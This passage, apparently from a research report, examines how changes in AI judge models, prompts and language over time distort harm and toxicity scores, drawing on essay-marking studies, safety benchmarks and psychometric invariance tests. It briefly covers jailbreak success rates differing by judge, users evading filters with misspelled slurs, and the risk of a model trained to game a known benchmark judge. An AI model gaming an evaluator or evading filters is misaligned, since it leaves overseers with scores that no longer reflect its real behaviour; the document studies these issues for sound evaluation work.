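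On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Severity lowers essay marks but raises harm scores. All twelve judges still correlated similarly with the human marks, at between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation stays the same if a judge raises or lowers every mark by the same amount, so it cannot show a difference in severity. On the English essays, the average marks of two trained humans differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the scale.

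A replacement harm rater can correlate with human labels as well as the old one did and still produce a very different flag rate, so choosing it on the basis of that correlation alone is risky.

The twelve judges included five pairs of older and newer models, and every pair showed a shift larger than chance would explain.

| Replacement | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
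| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one release and much harsher with the next. Version numbers didn't predict the size of the change either, since Sonnet shifted seven times as far as Opus between 4.5 and 4.6. Together with Zhang and Yang's results, this gives little reason to expect a provider's next judge to shift in the same direction as its last.

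Sunkavalli then calculated the effect of a school switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups. The second group would appear to score 133 points lower, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks. The remedy was to have each version score 100 essays that humans had already marked, then adjust its scores by their average difference from the human marks. This reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. A single school's result would still depend on which essays it happened to use, with an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases.

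Calibration improved individual marks much less. Before calibration, the harshest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. More elaborate conversions, such as linear and equipercentile equating, did little better or worse. On two of the four English essay sets, every judge was harsher toward good essays than toward weak ones, and a single adjustment applied to all scores cannot correct this.

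Detecting a shift took fewer essays than correcting one. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, needed about 100 essays. A developer could run the same kind of check on a harm rater continuously, with a sample size that depends on the smallest shift they want to detect.

The first of Sunkavalli's two failed predictions was that differences in severity between judges distort rankings of judges by agreement with humans. Removing those differences swapped the order of 16 pairs of judges, but even the largest swap was well within what chance could produce. The test could have missed small effects. It also covered only rankings of judges, so it does not show that a ranking of AI models would stay the same if the judge changed.

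Sunkavalli had also expected "silent drift", in which an update changes a judge's severity but not its agreement with humans. The agreement measure, which is sensitive to both severity and ranking, changed in four of the five pairs. So a team that monitors only agreement might notice a new judge, but it would need more texts and would not learn whether the new judge was harsher or more lenient.

### When the name stays the same

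All these comparisons require the evaluator to know which model produced each score. Providers often offer a model under an alias, a name they can redirect to a new version at any time. Pinning a model means requesting a specific dated version instead, or keeping a copy of an open-weight model and recording a cryptographic fingerprint of its files.

Pinning a hosted model to a dated version is the weaker safeguard, because a provider can alter how it runs the model without changing the date in its name. For this reason, Zhang and Yang treat their results from dated versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as descriptive. Sunkavalli likewise attributes the five shifts to the hosted services, meaning both the models and the software that runs them.

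To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli set aside twelve essays as "canaries" and had every judge score them at the beginning, middle and end of data collection, with randomness turned off. Partway through the study, all twelve requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had classed it as a legacy model and stopped serving it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. A dated version works only while the provider keeps it running, so an evaluator who wants to compare an old judge with its successor should have the old one score the anchor set, and save the results, before its retirement date.

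A judge also includes the software around the model, which can affect the verdicts. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But when the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and the team had not logged how often this happened. The rise could therefore have come from the debate or from this default. The team recommends saving the raw outputs and the number of unreadable replies along with the scores.

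### Equal accuracy and ageing judges

Yang and colleagues show why checking that a new judge is at least as accurate as the old one, as developers often do, is not enough to keep harm scores comparable. Across three updates of the commercial MiniMax judge, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points on any dataset they tested. But two equally accurate judges will have different flag rates if one makes more false positives and the other more false negatives.

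A larger judge is not more accurate on every task. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, but lowered it from 78% to 77% on a broader set of everyday instructions. Even the latest MiniMax judge changed its verdict in 14.7% of the misleading comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

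Keeping the same judge also carries a risk, because it may become less accurate as the models it scores improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from weaker and mostly older models, and then tested them on answers from stronger ones. On competition maths, accuracy fell for every combination of three base models and three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

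The retrained judges also did nearly as well on the old answers as the judges trained on those answers, and sometimes better. This favours rescoring everything with the new judge over scoring new outputs with the old one. The evidence is indirect, though, because maths answers are either right or wrong, the study measured accuracy without checking whether the retrained judge gave the same verdicts as the old one, and the "older" models were largely just weaker ones. The study also doesn't show whether an ageing safety judge loses accuracy in the same way on the polished, partly compliant replies of newer chatbots.

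### Tests with safety judges

The clearest direct test, Xinran Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), kept the same judge and changed its instructions. It collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety test, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under twelve differently worded prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from rewording the same type of instructions. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 3.2% to 5.2%.

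DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every prompt, but the order of the models in the middle changed between prompts. The prompt's effect varied even more by type of harm. The share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between prompts for copyright requests, but was zero under every prompt for harassment.

Xinran Zhang also compared three judge models and reports that GLM-5 gave a higher average harmful rate (14.2%) than Sonnet (7.9%) or MiniMax M2 (8.6%). But each judge received different prompt wordings, and GLM-5 got the ones that had also produced Sonnet's highest rates. Sonnet's published results for those wordings average about 17%, so GLM-5 was probably the more lenient of the two. On MiniMax's wordings, Sonnet's results average about 11.6%, which is also higher than MiniMax's 8.6%. An evaluator who changes the judge and its prompt at the same time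 could easily mistake a more lenient judge for a stricter one.

A different judge can also reverse the order of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A rule-based judge rated the attack successful in 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge rated it successful in 64% and 36%, respectively.

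Other replacements made almost no difference. *Membrane* (2026), which tests a filter for AI agents, replayed all 14,584 stored judge calls with GPT-5-Mini, a model from an unrelated family. On AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, the two judges agreed more than 99.6% of the time. No reported rate moved by more than 0.3 percentage points, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

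What the judge was asked probably explains much of the contrast. In the AgentHarm comparison, the judge had to decide whether the agent had refused, which is usually obvious. Whether a paraphrase of a song reproduces too much of it is debatable, and small differences in wording or model can change the verdict. Most harm scoring falls between the two. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, found only moderate correlations between several judges' verdicts on the same jailbreak attempts.

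There is little evidence on how successive versions of one safety judge differ. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested three neighbouring releases of GLM and two of GPT, and the differences within each family were too small to distinguish from sampling error. The language-model judges also reversed 4% to 8.6% of their decisions when given the same case again, so a change of that size between one run of the old version and one run of the new may not be caused by the new version.

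*aipsy-judge* (2026) describes three successive versions of a specialised judge model that scores chatbot conversations for psychological safety. The first round of training removed the judge's average leniency, as intended, but also made it omit the field that records whether a user is in crisis. Agreement on that field fell from 0.65 to 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Monitoring only the average score would have missed this failure. The second version restored the crisis field but scrambled the ranking of conversations by the safety of the advice given. The third version largely repaired that ranking.

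### What developers and benchmark operators disclose

In its June system card, Anthropic disclosed that it had changed its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the same replacement that produced the largest shift in Sunkavalli's essay scores. Deciding whether a model refused to write malware is much simpler than marking an essay, so Anthropic may well be right that the results would look only slightly different. Publishing both graders' verdicts on the same outputs would have shown the size of the difference.

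OpenAI reports a few older models beside each new one, but their scores are comparable only if the same grader scored every model in the table. If OpenAI ran an older model again instead of rescoring its stored outputs, a changed score would not isolate the effect of the grader, because a new run can produce different responses, particularly if the company has changed the product's settings.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, with the same panel of four judges scoring them all. The newer model did better in five families and worse in four, most clearly in Grok and GPT. A change in scenarios or judges can't explain these differences, because both stayed the same, but the panel could still have judged one generation's style more accurately than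 the other's.

Benchmark operators have more freedom to keep a judge stable, since their business is measurement. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a family of safety tests called AILuminate. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate 1.0 scored responses with a combination of open safety classifiers that MLCommons had tuned for the task. It then graded each system by comparing its number of violations with those of several reference models. If the operator rescores the reference models whenever it changes the judge, a generally stricter judge raises the counts for both the references and the system being graded, so much of the effect cancels. But MLCommons chose references that reflected the best open models of the time, and replacing them with safer ones would lower the grade of a system whose behaviour had not changed.

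In October 2026, the consortium's jailbreak benchmark adopted version 1.4 of the AILuminate standard. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, explain that the judge now gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either score counts as a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only the practical help score applies. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore counts as a violation.

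The standard keeps the scoring instructions in a separate document from the rules that turn scores into violations, which helps with long-term comparison. If MLCommons later decides that a score of 1 for practical help should count as a violation in some category, it can recalculate every old verdict from the stored scores without running a judge again. Switching to a new judge model would still require rescoring the old responses.

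The benchmark's main result is also less exposed to a change of judge than a plain flag rate. It compares each system's unsafe-response rate on ordinary harmful requests with its rate when the same requests are disguised as jailbreaks. Across the eight systems tested, the average rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. If the judge has the same sensitivity s and false-positive rate f in both conditions, the identity from the first section gives:

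gap = (s − f) × (true rate under attack − true rate without attack)

If a new judge's false-alarm rate, f, and the share of harmful responses it catches, s, both rose by the same number of percentage points, the gap would not change, because s − f would stay the same. If the judge caught more harmful responses without raising more false alarms, the gap would widen. But the assumption of equal error rates is doubtful, because jailbreaks often produce encoded or role-played replies that are harder to judge.

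Maple and colleagues publish the stages of the judging process, the scoring rubric and the measured error rates. They let only authorised reviewers see the names of the models that do the judging, their prompts, their decision thresholds and the rule for combining their verdicts. This secrecy is sound, because a developer who knew the judge could train a model to score well with it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether two releases used the same judge. The next release, version 1.1, will have an improved evaluator, a wider range of attacks and a new procedure for choosing systems, so a changed score could have several causes. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses and human labels from version 1.0, so it could run the new judge on the old responses and publish the difference.

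## How changes in language alter what a score means

Language drift could change what a flag rate of 3% means even if a developer kept its rater, prompts and threshold unchanged for ten years. The drift has four main sources: people coin new words, old words gain or lose a hostile sense, standards of harm shift, and the mix of topics or languages changes. Each affects at least one of the quantities that determine the flag rate, which are the true rate p, the rater's sensitivity s and its false-positive rate f.

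| Change | Example | True rate (p) | Sensitivity (s) | False-positive rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new insult replaces an old one | A coined nickname for a rival group | Same | Falls if the rater doesn't recognise it | Same |
| An old word gains a hostile sense | "Gammon" becomes a political insult | Rises only if people insult each other more | Falls | Same at first; may rise after retraining |
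| An old word loses its hostile sense | A group reclaims a slur | Falls | Roughly the same | Rises |
| Standards of harm shift | Readers start to see mockery of an accent as abuse | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The mix of topics or languages changes | More politics, less science | Usually changes | Changes if the rater handles some topics better | Changes for the same reason |

"Gammon" traditionally means cured ham, but in Britain it has also become a political insult. If forum users switch from calling each other idiots to calling each other gammon, just as often and with just as much contempt, the true rate of insults stays the same. A rater trained on older text will miss many of the new insults, so its sensitivity falls, which lowers the flag rate. The developer can restore the sensitivity by retraining the rater on recent posts, but the rater may then also flag recipes that mention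 gammon.

### New words and disguised spellings

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) describes users who evade filters by misspelling slurs or replacing them with innocent-looking words. It cites an experiment in which Perspective gave abusive comments much lower scores when the abusive words were misspelled or had punctuation between their letters.

Ali and colleagues ran older hate speech classifiers on newer social media posts, and accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. That drop doesn't show how much sensitivity changed, because the newer posts may also have covered different topics or been labeled more strictly.

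Updating a word list can introduce new errors. Ali and colleagues looked for new slurs by searching for words that people use in similar contexts to known ones. When they checked the candidates by hand, they rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. A developer who added every candidate automatically would catch more abuse but also raise more false alarms.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of new words more directly, using 341 pairs of sentences from Reddit. The sentences in each pair meant the same thing, but one contained a word, or a new sense of an old word, that had become current between 2020 and 2023. Examples are "doomscrolling", which was a new word, and "ice", which had come to mean a petrol or diesel car. A rater that handled the new usage correctly would give both sentences the same verdict.

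Of the 20 raters in the test, six changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. Perspective also classified the sentences most accurately overall.

A changed verdict can be either a missed insult or a new false alarm, and the published rate combines the two. A rater that labels every sentence harmless also gets a perfect result, because its verdict never changes. Most of the new words are unrelated to abuse, so the test mainly measures how raters handle unfamiliar vocabulary, and they could have more or less trouble with new slurs.

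### Words that keep their innocent meaning

A word that gains a hostile sense often keeps its old one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) list 19 English words with this history, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen". They started with more than 21,000 entries from existing lists of offensive words and compared newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. Together, the words have 117 dictionary senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory.

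A rater has to use context to tell whether "snowflake" is an insult or refers to snow. Flagging every use would inflate the abuse count when people write about the weather, while ignoring the word would miss the insult. Context doesn't always make the meaning clear, because some writers choose an ambiguous word so they can deny meaning harm.

Language models learn mostly from recent writing. Franzese and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as though it had always been offensive. A model scoring a newspaper from 1920 could therefore rate a passage as abusive even though readers at the time did not see it that way.

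The researchers tried to work around this. First they showed a model only the dictionary definitions of each word, not the word itself. Then they had two Gemini models pick out the offensive words in two roles, as a linguist of the early twentieth century and as a modern one. A word that was offensive in only one role became a candidate for the list. Two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the candidates on average, and single runs of the two different models agreed on about 5%, so a single run of a model playing a historical reader is poor evidence of how people once understood a word. The team eventually combined ten runs of each model and checked the remaining candidates by hand.

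All 19 words moved from neutral to hostile, but this doesn't show that words generally do. Newspapers seldom printed insults, while the modern collection includes tens of millions of posts from extremist forums, so the method was unlikely to find words that had become less hostile. Franzese and colleagues acknowledge this and point to slurs that their targets have reclaimed. They didn't measure how often harm raters misjudge the words on their list.

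### Twenty models on six years of posts

Researchers knew before ChatGPT that hate speech classifiers do worse on text written long before or after their training data. According to Franzese and colleagues, a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues, *Time of Your Hate*, found drops of more than 10–15% in a standard performance score. Work from that period used older, smaller kinds of model. To test whether newer ones had the same weakness, Di Bonaventura and colleagues had their 20 raters classify 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, drawn from a Singaporean dataset.

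They calculated an F1 score for each year. For hateful posts this is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A rater's F1 score for hateful posts is lower when it misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones, and a perfect rater scores 1. Between 2017 and 2022 this score fell for 15 of the 20 raters, while the equivalent score for harmless posts rose for 19. GPT-4o, the best performer overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely too heavily on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and so fail to recognise newer ones.

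The published scores suggest a simpler explanation for much of the decline: hateful posts became rarer in the samples. When hateful posts are rarer, a rater makes fewer correct flags relative to its false alarms, so its F1 score for hateful posts falls even if s and f stay the same. One model, FLAN-T5-small, flagged no hateful posts correctly in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but 29% of the 2022 sample.

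Given those shares, each rater's two F1 scores are enough to work out its approximate sensitivity and false-positive rate in each year.

| Rater | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Implied sensitivity | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 80% → 81% | 30% → 36% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 48% → 49% | 43% → 44% |
| Perspective | 0.49 → 0.44 | 35% → 34% | 7% → 8% |
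| FLAN-T5-large | 0.72 → 0.50 | 78% → 70% | 40% → 45% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large as their example of the decline, but its error rates hardly changed. GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts in both years and raised somewhat more false alarms. FLAN-T5-large got worse on both measures. These estimates are rough because the 2017 sample seems to have contained only about 120 posts, judging by the fractions that fit the published scores, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Still, a falling F1 score alone does not show that raters are missing newer forms of hate, and the same doubt applies to older studies that relied on it.

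The researchers also asked whether the usual undated benchmarks predict which raters do well on dated text. They ranked the 20 raters on four such benchmarks and compared each ranking with the raters' results on the dated posts and on the new words. None of the eight rank correlations, which ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, was strong. The researchers concluded that undated benchmarks don't reliably predict how well raters perform as language changes.

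The data can't support much more than that. All eight of the 90% confidence intervals include zero, and the one comparing the HateCheck benchmark with the dated posts runs from −0.59 to 0.13. The undated benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.36 on average, but with only 20 raters, the interval around a single correlation of that size would also include zero. The dated posts all come from one country and one website, so some of the disagreement may reflect where they were posted rather than when.

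### When readers' standards change

The meaning of "harmful" can change while the texts and the rater stay the same. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite research by Vylomova and Haslam (2021) showing that harm-related concepts have broadened over the past 50 years. If "bullying" once meant threats and now also covers leaving a colleague out of a group chat, more messages count as evidence of bullying even if nobody behaves worse. Standards can also change quickly, as when some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the Covid-19 pandemic.

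Suppose a rater flags 300 of 10,000 texts. By the old standard, 200 of the texts are harmful, and the rater catches 160 of them. Readers then come to regard another 100 texts as harmful, of which the rater had already flagged 20. The true rate of harmful texts rises from 2% to 3%. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, because the rater now catches 180 of 300 harmful texts, and the false-positive rate falls from 1.4% to 1.2%. The flag rate stays at 3%, so someone monitoring only that rate would not notice these changes.

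The right standard depends on the question. A developer checking whether this year's model is less abusive than one from five years ago should judge both by the same standard, old or new. To find out how many of today's users will feel insulted, the developer needs today's standard.

### When the mix of texts changes

An overall flag rate is an average, so it can rise even if every group of texts keeps the same rate. All it takes is for the groups with high rates to make up more of the total:

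R = Σ w·r

Here w is a group's share of the texts and r is its rate. To separate a change in the mix of groups from changes within the groups, an analyst can keep every w at its starting value and recalculate R with the later rates.

Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, analyzed 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. GPT-4.1 scored each tweet, and the share it rated severely uncivil rose from about 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–2022. Most of the rise remained with each party family's share of the tweets held at its 2017 level. On average, 87% of the rise came from parties becoming more uncivil, and 13% from the more uncivil parties posting a larger share of the tweets.

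The calculation controls only for the groups the analyst chooses. Törnberg and Chueri found that tweets about democracy and politics had about twice the average odds of severe incivility, while tweets about technology and media had less than a third of the average odds. Their calculation held the mix of parties constant but not the mix of topics, so some of the apparent change in behaviour may come from parties tweeting more about heated subjects. The same method would work for a chatbot's flag rate in everyday use, where the mix of requests changes from month to month.

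The result also depends on GPT-4.1 being equally good at spotting incivility in every year. It caught 65% of the tweets that human coders labelled severely uncivil, and 84% of its flags matched theirs. Törnberg and Chueri argue that such errors would make the trends look smaller than they are, provided the errors don't vary by party, country or time. The checks they list cover translation, country and party, but not year. If a model released in 2025 recognises the insults of 2022 more readily than those of 2017, part of the measured rise comes from the rater. They found the same upward trend with an open classifier, but they trained it on GPT-4.1's labels, so it may have learned the same errors.

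### Three decades of conversation and one classifier

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, ran Perspective on about 500 million comments from eight platforms, the oldest from 1989 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6. By that measure, 5% to 9% of the comments in the four Usenet collections were toxic, compared with 7% to 8% on Twitter and 1% to 9% on Reddit.

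The study's main claim is that certain patterns have persisted: longer conversations tend to contain a larger share of toxic comments, for example, and toxicity doesn't reliably drive people away. Techdirt's *No, The Internet Hasn’t Gotten Worse* (2024) took the study to mean something broader, that the internet is no more toxic than it used to be. The study's figures are a weak basis for comparing levels of toxicity because no platform spans the whole period. The Usenet data end in 2005, before almost all the other collections begin, so comparing the 1990s with the 2020s also means comparing different websites, topics and moderation rules.

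Even the narrower claim depends on how well a recent classifier handles old language. Avalle and colleagues judge every comment by current standards and accept that some of the Usenet comments they count as toxic might not have bothered people at the time. That choice is legitimate, but it means their figures can't show how hostile Usenet felt to its users. They also accept that Perspective may miss insults that use obsolete words.

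To test whether missed insults could change the relationship between length and toxicity, the researchers relabelled a random share of the non-toxic Usenet comments as toxic, repeating this 500 times for each error rate. The relationship was sensitive to small error rates in only one of the four Usenet collections, Talk.

The simulation tested the pattern but not the level of toxicity. If Perspective flags a share t of the comments and misses toxicity in a share m of the rest, the corrected level is t + m(1 − t). In the Talk collection, where Perspective flags 6% of comments, missing toxicity in 5% of the rest would raise the level to 10.7%. Usenet would then look more toxic than Twitter instead of slightly less toxic.

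The test was also lenient because it spread errors evenly over all comments. Such errors raise the measured toxicity of every conversation and, on average, shrink the slope only by the proportion m. Uneven errors could distort the pattern more. For instance, if outdated insults were most common in short exchanges, Perspective would underestimate toxicity there and make long conversations look more toxic by comparison.

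Avalle and colleagues got similar results with a threshold of 0.5 and, on another dataset, with two other classifiers. But these classifiers are also recent and may make the same mistakes as Perspective. A more direct check would be to have people who remember the slang of the period label a sample of Usenet comments.

Other long-running patterns have been less stable. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) followed individual users on Reddit and Wikipedia. Before 2013, users became less toxic the longer they stayed on a site. After that, they became more toxic. Besides Perspective, the researchers used a score based on downvotes, which record readers' reactions at the time and so don't depend on a modern classifier. Readers also downvote comments that are merely dull or wrong, but the reversal appeared in nearly all of the study's comparisons.

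### Comparing scores between languages

A rater can be as inconsistent between languages as between periods. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 in the other countries.

To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, the researchers scored a set of German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines before and after machine translation into English. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012 after translation. The translation probably didn't cause the drop by softening insults, because Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation. A few exact values also accounted for more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault in the classifier. A moderator using Perspective would have removed about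 four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

Errors in other languages can go the opposite way. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 would have flagged the English insult and missed the Hindi one, though a single word can't show how much the classifier underrated abuse in Hindi generally.

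Differences in the rater's accuracy between languages can create a false trend in a multilingual average. Suppose a chatbot is equally harmless in English and German, but the rater flags 1% of its English replies and 4% of its German ones. If German grows from 10% to 30% of the replies, the overall flag rate rises from 1.3% to 1.9%, an increase of almost half, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

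Translating a test set gives the chatbot roughly the same questions in each language, but the rater's sensitivity and false-positive rate still differ between languages. Translation can also change how harmful a text is. For example, a literal German translation of the British insult "gammon" just means ham. Even a good translation may offend readers in one country more than in another, so the true rate of harm depends on whose standard applies. Translating all the answers into English before scoring them would avoid differences in how the rater scores each language, but it would add translation errors.

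Hartmann and colleagues want developers to validate a rater separately in every language it supports. Törnberg and Chueri did much of this for GPT-4.1. Coders read 75% of the validation tweets in the original language and used machine translation for the rest. GPT-4.1's chance-corrected agreement with the coders was 0.84 for Romance languages, 0.83 for Germanic languages, 0.80 for Turkish and 0.76 for English. It was 0.63 for Greek, based on only 46 tweets. Agreement can be similar in two languages even when the mix of errors differs, so comparing the rate for Greek politicians with the rate for Spanish ones would require estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate in each language, at the threshold in use.

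## Testing whether scores mean the same thing at two dates

Psychologists have long had to compare scores across languages and generations. A vocabulary question can become harder because a word has gone out of fashion, and a personality questionnaire can change its meaning in translation, so they developed statistical tests of whether a score still measures the same thing. Applied to harm scores, these tests can detect a rater that has become more lenient about insults but not about threats. They cannot detect a rater that has become equally more lenient about everything, because its scores would look the same as if the texts had become less harmful.

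### The condition for a fair comparison

The condition that the tests check is measurement invariance:

P(X | θ, period) = P(X | θ)

Here X is the score or set of scores a text receives, and θ is its latent harm level. Under this condition, someone who knows a text's harm level learns nothing more about its likely score from its date.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) takes this definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith and calls invariance necessary for valid comparisons between populations. Its example is a personality test designed for people, which lacks invariance between people and language models. A chatbot and a person with the same score therefore may not share the trait.

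The first section compared AI models to exam candidates. To test a harm rater, it helps to look instead at single texts and the rubric's questions about them.

| Role | In an examination | In a harm evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | A pupil's ability | A text's latent harm level |
| Item | An exam question | A rubric question, such as whether the text insults someone |
| Rater | An examiner | A classifier, a language-model judge or a human annotator |
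| Group | A year group | A period |

When an analyst measures whole models instead, the prompts are the items, and they can be unfair too. OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, for example, may succeed more often against the earlier GPT models they targeted than against an equally safe newer one.

A rater's sensitivity can change even when invariance holds. Suppose that in both years a rater flags 90% of blatantly harmful texts and 50% of borderline harmful ones. If borderline cases grow from 20% to 60% of the harmful texts, the rater's sensitivity s falls from 82% to 66%, although it treats each kind of text as before. An analyst who corrected this year's flag rate with last year's sensitivity would therefore get a wrong estimate of the true rate.

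### Four levels of invariance

Invariance can hold partly, and the usual way to describe how far it holds is a factor model. Suppose a judge answers several rubric questions about each text on a numerical scale. For each question, the model is:

x = τ + λθ + ε

The answer x depends on the text's latent harm level θ. The loading λ is the number of points the answer rises when θ rises by one. The intercept τ is the average answer for a text with θ = 0, and ε is noise. (This τ is not Kendall's τ, the rank correlation.) Analysts distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before it.

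| Level | What must match in both periods | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which trait | No numerical comparison, only the claim that both sets of scores concern the same kind of harm |
| Metric | Every loading λ | Gaps between models within each period |
| Scalar | Every intercept τ | Average harm levels in different periods |
| Strict | The variance of every ε | The spread of scores, and flag rates, in different periods |

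Configural invariance would fail if the old judge scored a question about threats as another sign of hostility, while the new judge scored it by whether the writer could carry out the threat. The question's scores would then group with those of different questions in each period.

Without metric invariance, a change of judge can make two chatbots seem to have converged when neither has changed. If their outputs average θ = 2 and θ = 3, their scores differ by one point on a question with a loading of 1, but by only half a point if the new judge's loading is 0.5.

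A trend line needs scalar invariance. If the loadings and intercepts both match at the two dates, a change in the average answer equals λ times the change in average θ, and none of it is due to a change in the judge.

Psychologists who compare averages can often stop there, but flag rates also depend on noise. Suppose the part of a toxicity score that reflects real harm has an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the rater adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 flags about 7.9% of texts. A new rater whose noise has half the standard deviation would flag only 3.7% of the same texts, even though the average score would still be 0.30. With normally distributed noise, strict invariance is equivalent to the full condition P(X | θ, period) = P(X | θ).

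To test for these levels, an analyst first fits a model whose values can differ between periods. The analyst then forces the loadings to match, then the intercepts, then the noise, and checks at each step whether the model fits the scores noticeably worse. Automated evaluations can include so many texts that even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than whether the test detects it.

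### How one rubric question can create a trend

Suppose a judge scores texts for insults, contempt and threats, and the average text in 2025 has θ = 2. The table shows the average answers that year, followed by two possible explanations for a lower insult score in 2026. Either harm falls by 0.6, or harm stays the same but a new judge no longer counts mild swearing as an insult, which lowers the insult question's intercept by 0.6.

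| Question | λ | τ in 2025 | Average, 2025 | 2026 if harm falls | 2026 if only the judge changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Contempt | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.10 | 1.62 | 2.10 |
| Threat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Mean of the three | | | 2.10 | 1.64 | 1.90 |

If only the judge changes, an analyst who published the mean would report a 10% fall in harm that never happened. The analyst can tell the two cases apart by comparing the separate answers, because a real fall in θ lowers every answer in proportion to its loading, while the change of judge lowers only one.

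A classifier that returns a single toxicity score does not allow this check, because a drop in θ and a drop in τ would explain a fall in that score equally well. To test an old trend line for invariance, an analyst needs the answers to several questions about each text, and a published percentage does not include those answers.

### The precedent of rising IQ scores

The rise in IQ scores over much of the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, is a famous trend that failed these tests. Researchers have long argued over whether people were becoming more intelligent. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined whether five intelligence tests measured the same thing in successive generations. Their data included Dutch results from an adult intelligence test between 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test between 1984 and 1995, and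 a children's test between 1982 and 1993. They also reanalysed two datasets published by other researchers.

They concluded that invariance between generations was untenable. Some subtests had uniform bias, meaning that people from different generations with the same underlying ability got scores that differed by a constant amount. In the factor model this is a shifted intercept. The result shows that nobody can read the size of a real gain directly from the scores, but it does not prove that ability stayed the same.

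An unchanged intelligence test taken by successive generations resembles an unchanged classifier applied to changing language. But publishers also revise their tests, as AI developers refresh their benchmarks. Researchers commonly handle a revision by giving the same people both versions and comparing their IQs, although the versions may differ too much for the comparison to mean much. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* instead examined questions that were the same, or nearly the same, in the French adult tests of 1989, 1999 and 2009. It found that people of equal ability had different chances of answering some questions correctly depending on the date, which biased the measured change in intelligence. An AI developer who replaces most of a benchmark but keeps some old prompts could run the same kind of check on those prompts.

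### Finding the question that changed

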